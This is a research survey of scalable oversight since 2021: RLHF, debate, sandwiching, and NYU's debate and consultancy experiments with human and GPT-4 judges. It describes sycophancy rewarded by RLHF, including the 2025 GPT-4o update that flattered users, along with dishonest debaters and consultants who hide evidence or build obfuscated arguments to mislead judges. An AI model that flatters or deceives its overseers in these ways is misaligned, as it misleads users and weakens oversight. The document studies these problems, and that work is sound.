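# Academic and government groups in scalable oversight research since 2021

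## The oversight problem and how outside groups could study it

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on how to supervise an AI system correctly on tasks that the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. The supervisor may be a person or a weaker model, and may choose between two answers, give a score or write a critique. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines the aim as supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. Until about 2021, a few AI companies did most of this work. Universities, fellowship programmes, independent researchers and government institutes have since taken on a good part of it.

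### What human ratings reward

Suppose a driver asks two mechanics whether a car's brakes will last another winter. One says they are fine. The other describes a crack in a disc, shows a photograph of it and recommends a new set. The driver cannot tell a cracked disc from a sound one, so rates the second mechanic higher for giving the better explanation. New brakes will work whether or not the old disc was cracked, so the driver never finds out who was right. A garage that paid its mechanics by such ratings would end up with mechanics who explain well, whether or not their diagnoses are correct.

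AI companies train chat models in a similar way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model is then trained to produce answers with high predicted scores. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) notes that the method depends on a person's ability to judge whether an output is correct or valuable. When raters can't judge this, RLHF rewards answers that persuade them, even if those answers are wrong.

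Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mechanism for one kind of persuasive answer, agreement with a user's false belief. In the idealised case, training reweights the probability that the original model gives to each answer *y*:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here *r* is the learned reward and β is the strength of the training. A trait becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with the exponential factor among the original model's answers. When β is small, this depends on average rewards, so if answers that agree with the user's mistake score higher on average than answers that correct it, agreement becomes more common. A slight bias among the raters is enough to start the process, because the reward model learns the bias and training amplifies it. In the experiments, such reward gaps were common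 and shifted behaviour in every configuration tested. In tasks with a mechanical check, such as a unit test for code or a proof checker, a biased reward instead means that somebody wrote the check badly, and it can be fixed.

A public example came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on a new reward signal, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that trials with a small number of users had looked good, and that the company launched the update although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company's early assessment was that several changes together caused the problem, so the clicks were probably only one cause. People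 can spot flattery fairly easily once they look for it, but a rater may see no sign that an answer in a specialist field is wrong.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed that a person judging an AI's answer should also hear an opposing AI argue against it. Two AI debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge then picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the debaters are trained to win. The proposal depends on the single assumption that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

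"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a choice of holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one of many possible lines of argument, but strong debaters each choose the line that serves them best, so its result is evidence about all the others.

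A mathematical version shows how much work this can save. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. She must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the halves is false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. This method lets a judge who can make only quick checks settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. A judge who checks a lone answer can settle only problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify. The result assumes perfect play, meaning that Bob always knows which half is false.

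The only full experiment in the 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier trained to identify a digit from a few of its pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on randomly chosen pixels to 88.9% with debate, and with four pixels it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. Much of the gain depended on making the dishonest debater commit to one false digit at the start. Without that rule, accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The debaters could not fake pixels and the classifier had no opinions they could appeal to, so the test had little bearing on human judges. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe what they wanted to hear. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises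 the related concern that current methods assume one person can judge every subquestion correctly, when experts may disagree on some subquestions in hard research.

The best-known objection to debate came out of trials with human debaters. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. The honest debater can then say only that there is probably a flaw somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, and the judge has no good way to tell the two cases apart. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later tried to solve this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, with a new form of debate.

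### Sandwiching

Any such method is hard to evaluate, because on a question that nobody can check, nobody can tell whether the judge got it right. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a 2021 post written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra suggested a way around this. Cotra's example was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies. It could probably have given better health advice than strangers on a web forum, but by default it imitated those strangers. The challenge was for people who knew less medicine than the model to get its best advice, and to know that they had.

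Cotra proposed picking a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people, the novices, and less capable than another, the experts. The novices try to get good work out of the model without help from the experts, who mark the results only at the end. For instance, people who cannot program might supervise a coding model, or people fluent only in French might supervise a model that translates into English. If the novices, using some method of oversight, come close to what the experts would have achieved, the method has worked on a task where experts could check the results.

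A reader commenting on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* objected that the problem is centuries old and still unsolved. A business owner who knows no law can hire a lawyer to draft a contract, but an owner who knows law will usually get a better one. Cotra agreed that work that looks good without being good was a major problem, and thought that attempts at sandwiching might spur the search for better methods. The objection gives a reason to expect failures but doesn't invalidate the test, because the experts in a sandwiching experiment would identify those failures when they marked the work.

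At Anthropic, Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment based on this plan, in a simplified form. Their participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and the researchers used published answer keys instead of live experts. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many on specialised subjects. QuALITY has questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but the participants had five minutes. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it.

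| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone (average) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model (average) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, votes pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The pairs did much better than either the person or the model alone, and the participants' notes suggest how. On the exam questions, they learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked many small questions before the main one, or reset the conversation and asked about each answer option separately, to see whether the model contradicted itself. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

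The averages need some care because they rest on only four people per task. The researchers left out one person from each group who had scored far above the others unaided (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), and whom the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which no real overseer would, although their accuracy hardly changed between the first and second halves of the assisted work. Their overconfidence is more troubling for oversight. On the MMLU questions where the pooled vote reached 99% confidence, the highest possible, the answer was right 81% of the time. Some participants had accepted false claims that sounded plausible.

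### What outside groups could and could not do

That experiment used an unpublished Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters, and nobody outside the company could have repeated the work on it. Cotra had said in 2021 that such research had been possible "mostly only in industry AI labs".

Outside groups could study debate without a model. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed using people as the debaters, so that a psychologist could run an experiment on whether honest arguments win. They wrote that a good test question needs a true answer that the experimenter knows and a false one that looks plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, who still needs some facts to check, and the full argument must be too long to fit into the debate. Their own informal trials showed how easily the design can go wrong. In a debate on theoretical computer science,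 the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next debate, they let the judge ask questions.

A group at New York University took up the idea. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the university's joint work with Anthropic, Bowman (2023) said the group began with human debaters because language models were not yet reliable enough to be interesting.

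Experts are expensive, though, and few have practice arguing for something false. Hiding a text from the judge avoids the need for them. Anyone who has spent half an hour with a story is an expert on it compared with a judge who has not seen it, and the debaters can quote short passages as evidence. Irving and colleagues had already recommended this kind of substitution in 2018, replacing a debater who "thinks better" with one who "knows more". QuALITY, which Bowman's group at New York University had built, supplied the stories and questions that people could not answer by skimming. The same setting allows a comparison with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single expert who argues for the correct answer half the time. *Empirical Progress on Debate* treats consultancy as the stand-in for RLHF.

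Hiding the story from the judge has limits as a test. Bowman pointed out that if a debate runs long enough, the debaters end up quoting the whole story and the judge can just read it. Irving raised a deeper doubt in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, saying that the debaters in these tests know more than the judge, but that their advantage may be of another kind in tasks that call for reasoning. Good results with hidden stories are therefore weak evidence about a model that reasons better than its judge.

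OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through a programming interface in 2020. Other companies, including Meta and Mistral, later published the weights of some of their models (the numbers that training produces), so anyone with suitable hardware could run and retrain them. This access let university groups use models as debaters and judges.

An outside group still could not do everything a company could. Customers of a paid interface can question a model, but they cannot see its weights and have little control over its training, and companies often keep their strongest systems to themselves for a time. Training debaters to win takes many rounds of reinforcement learning and a lot of computing power. At the time of Bowman's talk, an Anthropic researcher was leading the work of training Claude 2, the company's own model, to debate, while the finished university study had used human debaters.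 Small experiments also miss problems. Irving has written that the oversight experiments since 2018, on debate and other methods, were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments.

The main outside efforts, by date:

- **2021–2023:** New York University holds debates between people, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) describe in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.
- **2023–2024:** The same university writes harder questions and trains AI debaters.
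- **2024:** Research fellows test more persuasive debaters.
- **2025–2026:** University and independent researchers study when oversight fails.
- **May 2025:** The UK AI Security Institute sets out a safety argument, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues' *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025).
- **June 2025:** Researchers at the institute and elsewhere publish prover-estimator debate.
- **July 2025:** The institute announces The Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers.
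- **February 2026:** Theorists ask how much a judge must check, in Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues' *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026).
- **September 2026:** The Australian AI Safety Institute collaborates on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), with Australian government funding.
- **2026:** Part of the UK institute's work moves to Resolution, a new nonprofit.

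## New York University's debates between people, 2021–2023

Samuel Bowman's group at New York University (NYU) ran three experiments on whether debate helps people answer questions about stories. In the two 2022 experiments, arguments for and against each answer did not measurably help the judges. In 2023, judges who followed a debate were right more often than judges who questioned a single expert. All three experiments used questions from the same collection, so the difference in results must come from how the group ran the debates, what it compared them with, or chance.

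### Questions that skimming rarely answers

The collection, *QuALITY* (2021), began as a test for language models, most of which could then read only a few hundred words at a time. To make it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues hired 22 writers, most with degrees or work experience in literature or teaching. A writer read a text of up to 6,000 words and wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers. Most of the texts are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. The rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction.

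Two sets of readers then tested every question. Five people had 40 seconds each to skim the text or search it for keywords. Another three or five people read the whole text with no time limit. These slower readers chose an answer and reported whether the question had a single best answer, how much of the text it depended on, and which wrong answer was the most tempting. The NYU group dropped questions that most of the slower readers found ambiguous or unanswerable, or on which no answer won a majority, and kept 6,737 of 7,620. About half of the questions went into a "hard" subset because most of the skimmers got them wrong, and the writers earned a bonus for each one. The process cost $9.10 per question.

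Three new readers then answered a sample of the questions without a time limit. Their majority answer matched the official one on 93.5% of the questions, and on 89.1% of the hard subset. Questions like these meet Irving and Askell's conditions for a debate experiment. A judge who has not read the stories can't rely on general knowledge, because most of them are obscure fiction.

"Hard" here means hard to answer in 40 seconds, and few of the questions depend on the whole story. The slower readers thought that a hard question needed a third or more of the text only 26% of the time. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that read long texts, reuses 202 of the questions, with labelling errors corrected, and reports that most QuALITY questions can be solved by extracting paragraphs. A debater can often support such an answer with a few well-chosen quotations, which makes debates about the stories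 practical but also easier than a dispute about, say, a body of medical research.

### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

The group first planned to use reading time in place of expertise. Someone who had read a story would count as the expert, and someone who had only glanced at it would be the judge. According to Bowman's *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022), the group wanted people to answer hard questions about a text reliably without spending the 20 minutes or so it takes to read.

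Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues ran the first test in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). They gave each question two answer choices, the correct one and a tempting false one. They hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for one of the answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three short quotations as evidence. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and it was five times as large for false answers because those are harder to defend. The 194 judges, recruited through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations from both sides, and some saw the arguments as well.

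One question was about what showed the humility of Si Pond, a space pilot who has just retired. The correct answer is that he did not realise people in a smart bar would treat him as a celebrity. The false answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the false answer quoted a line saying that Pond "would have preferred something a bit more tangible". The format did not allow replies, so an opponent could not object that wanting a better present hardly shows humility.

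Quotations improved the judges' accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. On the questions whose false answer had tempted both skimmers and careful readers, about half the total, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. In pilot rounds, giving people 120 seconds instead of 60 made almost no difference, so a shortage of time probably wasn't the main reason the arguments didn't help.

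A survey of the judges suggests one reason. Of the 91 who replied, 21 said they ignored the arguments from the start or gave up on them after being misled. Those who reported reading the quotations did better than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Judges also slightly preferred longer arguments and answers with more quotations behind them. Parrish and colleagues suspected that judges needed rebuttals, since the two writers had worked independently and neither had pointed out flaws in the other's case.

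For its second test, the group added rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had new writers attack each of the existing arguments. They also hired better judges, keeping the best 16 of 32 after a trial, and allowed them five minutes per judgment. Judges answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments, and could abstain either time. For comparison, they answered other questions with the story and the quotations but no arguments.

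| Two-turn experiment, weak incentive to abstain | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations only, first judgment | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Quotations and arguments, first judgment | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Quotations only, second judgment | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

Judges did slightly worse with arguments than without them, though the difference was not statistically significant. When the payment scheme rewarded abstaining unless a judge was at least 75% sure, judges were wrong about as often with arguments (13.3% of the time) as without them (13.7%).

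Members of the group rated a sample of the arguments from 1 to 10 against the best case they could imagine, and every type averaged above 7. About nine in ten of the counter-arguments for the correct answer clearly responded to the point they were attacking. Poor writing therefore does not explain the result, though the questions may be part of the reason. On questions of fact, Parrish and colleagues observed that the writer with the false answer was at a strong disadvantage and resorted to lies or quotations out of context. On questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, both answers were defensible to some degree, though the official one was better.

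Beth Barnes, who had run earlier debate trials at OpenAI, raised a related problem in a comment on Bowman's post. Readers often can't say why they think a passage implies something, since they go by tone, word choice and a sense of what such stories usually mean. An honest debater who is right about the implication may therefore have no argument to offer. Paul Christiano strongly suspected that debates with more turns could handle these questions, and wrote that if they could not, it would be a significant reason to revise views of debate or human reasoning. After the second null result, Bowman remained broadly optimistic about debate, "but not on this task" and not with such tight limits on time and discussion. The group's positive result in 2023 nevertheless came from QuALITY.

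### Debates over a hidden story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports the group's new experiment, in which judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters chose to quote. The group also chose questions that were harder to settle. It used only those questions in the hard subset that every slow reader had answered correctly, and removed any that needed just a sentence or two of context. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability within five percentage points of 50%.

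Nineteen people, all employed by the university at the time, served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' training in Jewish legal reasoning. They debated from February to August 2023, after pilots in autumn 2022.

The judge began each debate by stating a probability for each answer. The two debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, so that neither could frame the question first. After that they took turns, with up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge knew they were in the story, although a debater could still quote out of context. The judge saw neither debater's speech until both were ready, because the debater with the false answer often took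 longer to write and the delay would have revealed which answer was false.

After each round, the judge could ask questions, demand specific evidence and explain what still seemed doubtful. The judge also updated the probabilities, which the debaters could see, and decided whether to continue. In pilots without this exchange, judges stayed confused about basic points, and honest debaters stopped too early because they overestimated how clear their case was.

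The debates differed from the 2018 proposal in three notable ways. First, the judge could take part. Second, the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, which guaranteed that exactly one argued for the official answer. Third, the researchers did not tell judges to vote automatically against anyone they caught in a lie. An automatic penalty might have punished the wrong debater, since even a skilled and honest reader can misremember a plot. Judges still usually turned against a debater after an obvious lie.

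### The price of another round

To stop debates from running until the debaters had quoted the entire story, the group charged the judge for each extra round:

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

Here *p* is the final probability the judge puts on the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who immediately put 100% on the correct answer would score 0, and one who immediately put 50% on it would score −1. Putting 10% on it loses 3.3 points. Because confident mistakes lose so many points, judges get the best average score by reporting what they believe. They earned an hourly wage regardless of score, but their scores determined their rank on a leaderboard.

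Suppose a judge has already asked for two extra rounds and assigns the correct answer a probability *p* of 0.8. If the judge stops now, the score is log₂(0.8) − 0.10, or −0.42. If a third extra round would raise *p* to 0.9, the score becomes log₂(0.9) − 0.15, or −0.30. The round is worthwhile because it raises the log term by 0.17 and the penalty by only 0.05. Raising *p* to just 0.83 would have been enough to improve the score.

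A real judge has to allow for the chance that the answer they currently favour is wrong. Before the penalty, a well-calibrated judge who is 80% sure can expect a score of −0.72, and one who is 90% sure can expect −0.47. So the third round is still worth the penalty if the judge expects to be 90% sure of one answer or the other afterwards.

### Consultancy, the comparison condition

To find out whether the opponent made a difference, the group compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert, the consultant. The consultant is assigned a false answer in half of the sessions, and the judge doesn't know which ones. The consultant gets twice as many characters per turn as a debater, so each round can hold as much argument and quotation as a round of debate.

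The researchers designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. In both, one person has to assess the claims of a better-informed source, with no opponent to point out omissions. Training with RLHF may produce a model that misleads people by accident, whereas a consultant assigned the false answer misleads the judge on purpose. The researchers also acknowledged that a chat model, unlike a consultant, may well be right more than half of the time.

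This makes consultancy a harsh stand-in for ordinary use, since companies don't tell their chatbots to defend randomly chosen answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites later researchers who criticised this form of consultancy, in which the consultant can't choose which answer to defend, as a benchmark. It is still a common comparison. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) lists two further sets of experiments, both from 2024, in which judges were again less accurate with such a consultant than with a debate.

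In consultancy, judges learned to ask for the lines before and after a quotation, to demand evidence against the other answer, and to tell the consultant their own version of the plot and watch for contradictions. Dishonest consultants learned to seem cooperative and, when asked for evidence on the other side, to say the story contained none.

One question used in both procedures asked the judge why Pashkov, a Soviet agent in the spy comedy "The Cool War", sells ammunition to two Cubans. The official answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the false one is that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. Pashkov gives the false answer strong support when he tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

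In the debate, the honest side pointed to a later scene in which Pashkov pockets an invoice from the Cubans' table and leaves it in a stolen car, and the authorities arrest the Cubans. The judge's probability for the correct answer went from 50% to 30%, then 60%, then 99% over three rounds. In the consultancy, the expert argued for the false answer and kept returning to the line about the United States. When the judge asked what a supporter of the other answer would cite, the consultant mentioned the arrests but not the planted invoice. After eleven rounds, the judge put 60% on the false answer and gave up. The pair shows how a consultant can hide evidence, but the researchers chose it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

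### What the judges got right and wrong

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

With human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. If the two procedures were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. The researchers estimated that judges could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy, because debaters who had read the stories thought some official answers were arguable or wrong.

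Debates were also 68% as long as consultancies, and they revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% for consultancies. Debates may have been shorter because a debater's claim carries some weight if the opponent fails to refute it, while a consultant has to support everything with quotations. The average score in consultancy was below −1, which means that the typical judge would have scored better by giving even odds at the start and stopping there.

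Judges' calibration error, the average gap between how sure they said they were and how often they were right, was also lower in debates than in consultancies. When judges were less than 90% sure, they tended to underestimate their accuracy in debates and overestimate it in consultancies. At the highest confidence levels, they were overconfident in both. Judges who were at least 95% sure after a debate were right 88% of the time. If an overseer stopped checking answers at that level of confidence, roughly one in eight of those answers would still be wrong.

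The researchers went back through every mistaken judgment in the human sessions and marked the causes, allowing more than one for each.

| Cause of a mistaken judgment | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | does not apply |
| Honest side made poor use of its evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
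| Dishonest side played on a false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Faulty question or official answer | 4% | 13% |

Many of the mistakes in debates look fixable. Requiring judges to wait one more round before deciding, either after the first round or after they change their minds, would give the opponent a chance to reply. More practised debaters would miss less evidence. Half of the mistakes in consultancy have a cause that should get worse as consultants become more skilled, because they would be better at hiding information. The researchers therefore argued that debate's advantage over consultancy should grow as AI systems improve. However, the percentages are based on only about 25 mistakes in each condition, and the dishonest debater would also become more skilled.

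The sessions with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, were meant to test the same idea with the model in place of the human experts and people still judging. Debate had no advantage in these sessions, as judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater. It used about a third as much quotation per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was material it had already given, compared with 3% for the humans. It was also unconvincing when it argued for a false answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant had the false answer and only 74% of the time when it had the true one. Human consultants with the false answer, by contrast, fooled the judge in 40% of sessions.

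The researchers interpreted the two sets of results as a trend in which better debaters raise accuracy in debate and better consultants lower accuracy in consultancy. The evidence for this trend is thin because it compares only people and GPT-4, which differ in much more than skill, and neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from the human ones. GPT-4 may also have lied poorly because it was trained to be helpful and honest. A proper test needed debaters of many different strengths, which research fellows and the NYU group built in 2024.

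### How far to trust the ten-point gap

With samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval for a ten-point difference runs from roughly zero to roughly 20 points. The researchers had expected a clear difference between human debate and human consultancy and treated it as their main comparison, but they ran several others and did not correct for making multiple comparisons. A second analysis, which accounted for differences in judges' skill, gave a p-value of 0.0487, barely under the usual threshold of 0.05.

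Judges differed a great deal. The two best were right in all 36 debates they judged, while the others were right about 79% of the time. Singling out the best judges after seeing the results makes the others look worse than they should, but it shows how much the overall accuracy depends on a few careful people.

The group also collected data for the conditions at different times. Debates began in February, but the researchers developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 to the software in July. By then, some participants had left, others had joined, and those who remained had months of practice at judging debates. That practice may have helped them judge consultancy, since they already knew the kinds of stories and questions involved, but they were still learning how to interrogate a consultant, which may have hurt them. The data do not separate these effects. Random assignment from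 the start would have separated them, but a single debate took around two hours, and the project ran for nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results.

Every question in the NYU study concerned a science fiction story about which the judge had no prior opinion, so the study could not show what happens when a judge starts with a strong, mistaken belief. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) addressed that gap with judges who held mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19, comparing 448 debates with 448 consultancies on factual claims about the disease. Debate produced higher accuracy in both groups, though people with mainstream views benefited most. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, however, Julian Michael, who co-led the NYU study, said that Google DeepMind had found no benefit when it tried debate on exam questions with no hidden text and a weaker language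 model as judge.

Irving raised the most serious doubt, that knowing more than the judge may differ from reasoning better than the judge. Once the right passage was on the screen, the judge could understand it as well as the debaters. In a dispute about a proof or a drug trial, the judge may have every relevant document and still not follow the argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites the criticism that verified quotations and privileged access to the truth limit how fully such experiments can test the advantages theory predicts for debate.

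*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* lists knowledge learned from many examples as an open problem for debate, since debaters can't always quote it. A doctor who has seen thousands of scans, for example, may recognise a tumour without being able to point to the feature that identifies it. The researchers also saw no sign that obfuscated arguments were a significant problem, but they had little reason to expect any, because a debate that depends on 3.5% of a short story leaves few places to hide an error. The dishonest debaters may simply have failed to find the best way to deceive a judge, in which case the judges' 84% accuracy partly reflects the students' limited skill at lying.

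All three experiments were fairly independent of the AI companies. Eric and Wendy Schmidt and the US National Science Foundation supported all three, and Samsung and Apple also contributed to the single-turn study. Open Philanthropy contributed to the 2023 debates, and OpenAI provided free access to GPT-4 for them. By then, Bowman had positions at both Anthropic and the university. None of the funders had an obvious stake in debate beating consultancy, and the group had already published two results that went against its hopes.

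### What changed between 2022 and 2023

The researchers named three differences that might explain why debate worked the second time: the judge could no longer see the story, could ask questions, and could extend the debate. The debaters were also stronger, and debate was compared against a different baseline, which matters at least as much.

The 2022 experiments compared judges who read arguments with judges who had only the story and the quotations, and in the two-turn study the latter scored about 75%. The 2023 study instead compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant was wrong half the time. Judges with no help would have scored 50%, so even consultancy improved accuracy substantially. The 2023 study did not test judges who skimmed the story themselves, and it filtered its questions differently, so its 84% for debate can't be compared with the earlier 75%. Debate may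 well still add little for a judge who can look at the source.

The best-supported explanation for why the arguments became useful is that the judge could no longer see the story. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes a test on QuALITY with one version of Claude 2 as the judge and another as the debater. Each side gave one argument without seeing the other's, much as in the NYU group's first null result, but the judge could not see the story. The judge got 73% of the questions right before any training and 78% afterwards, compared with about 67% for a judge that saw only the question and the two answers. So arguments without any rebuttal can help a judge who cannot see the story. But because the baseline was a judge given no arguments, the test doesn't show whether two advocates are better than one.

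The evidence for longer exchanges is weaker. In the two-turn study, adding a round of rebuttal made no difference. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), for which the NYU group trained models to debate about hidden stories, reports that judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. Human debaters may use the extra rounds better. In the debate about "The Cool War", the judge was leaning the wrong way after the first round, and a quarter of the mistakes in human debates were made by judges who ended the debate after one round. The researchers suggested that the prospect of another round may also have kept debaters honest from the start, because a lie in the opening statement could be exposed later.

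Questions from the judge probably raised accuracy in general, since the pilots without them led to confusion. They can't explain the gap between debate and consultancy, because judges could question the consultant just as freely. That gap is the only result that directly supports having an opponent. The analysis of mistakes is consistent with it, because in half of the failed consultancies the judge never saw the evidence that an opponent would have had strong reason to quote. The group did not vary the other features one at a time, so how much each contributed is a matter of judgment.

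## New York University's harder questions and trained debaters

In the NYU group's 2023 study, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. But the debaters' only advantage over the judges was that they had read the story, and they were students who may not have lied very well. To address both weaknesses, the group next had experts write science questions that take years of training to answer, asked people who could not program to judge disputes about code, and trained a language model to win debates.

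### Questions that a web search rarely answers

David Rein, Betty Li Hou and six colleagues, including Julian Michael and Samuel Bowman, released GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") at the end of 2023. It has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. People who had a doctorate in the field or were studying for one wrote the questions. A second expert answered each draft and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a third expert answered the new version. Three people with similar training in other fields then tried the question with full access to the web, and on average spent more than half an hour on it. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* said this cross-testing showed that the chemistry questions were really hard for physicists.

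Experts in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly and people outside it answered 34% correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Guessing would give 25%. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* notes that many of the experts' errors were slips on very difficult questions, not disagreements about the answer. Leaving out the slips that the experts later recognised raises their accuracy to 74%.

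Rein had scalable oversight in mind, and mentioned it first when asked in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading* at what point existing evaluations had come to seem inadequate. GPQA measures the gap between experts and non-experts that a sandwiching experiment depends on. If debates between models raised non-experts' accuracy from 34% to about 65%, the debaters must have conveyed something the non-experts had not found in half an hour of searching.

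It is less clear that GPQA tests reasoning. The From the New World article treats the questions as a test of retrieving information that search engines miss. If that is right, the gap GPQA creates is still one of knowledge, though much larger than the gap created by a hidden story. Michael noted in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that Google DeepMind found no benefit from debate on exam questions that included GPQA.

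AI companies also use the questions to measure what their models can do. Tim Scarfe, who interviewed Rein, said that every major AI lab uses GPQA as a capability benchmark, and Epoch AI checks developers' published scores against its own runs. Most of these scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The best system based on GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA in 2023. According to the speaker in the Epoch AI talk, the benchmark became saturated in the winter of 2025, meaning that the top models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart.

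By September 2026, the top score in Vals AI's tests on *GPQA Diamond* was 95.45%, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on it. Artificial Analysis has since recorded 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Comparing these scores with the experts' 65% exaggerates the models' lead, because the experts' score comes from the wider collection, and the makers chose the Diamond questions partly because experts had agreed on the answers.

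These scores also limit how oversight researchers can use GPQA. A current model answers nearly all the questions correctly, so it can't stand in for a judge who doesn't know the answers. It could still debate in front of people who don't know the science, and the answer key would show how often the debates misled them.

### Judging code without knowing how to program

The group used programming for its own test of a real gap in expertise. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (2024) describes two pilots in which people with no coding experience had to work out what a short Python function does. Each question showed the function, an input and two possible outputs, the true one and a plausible false one that GPT-4 had made up. The judges could question the models and use a search box.

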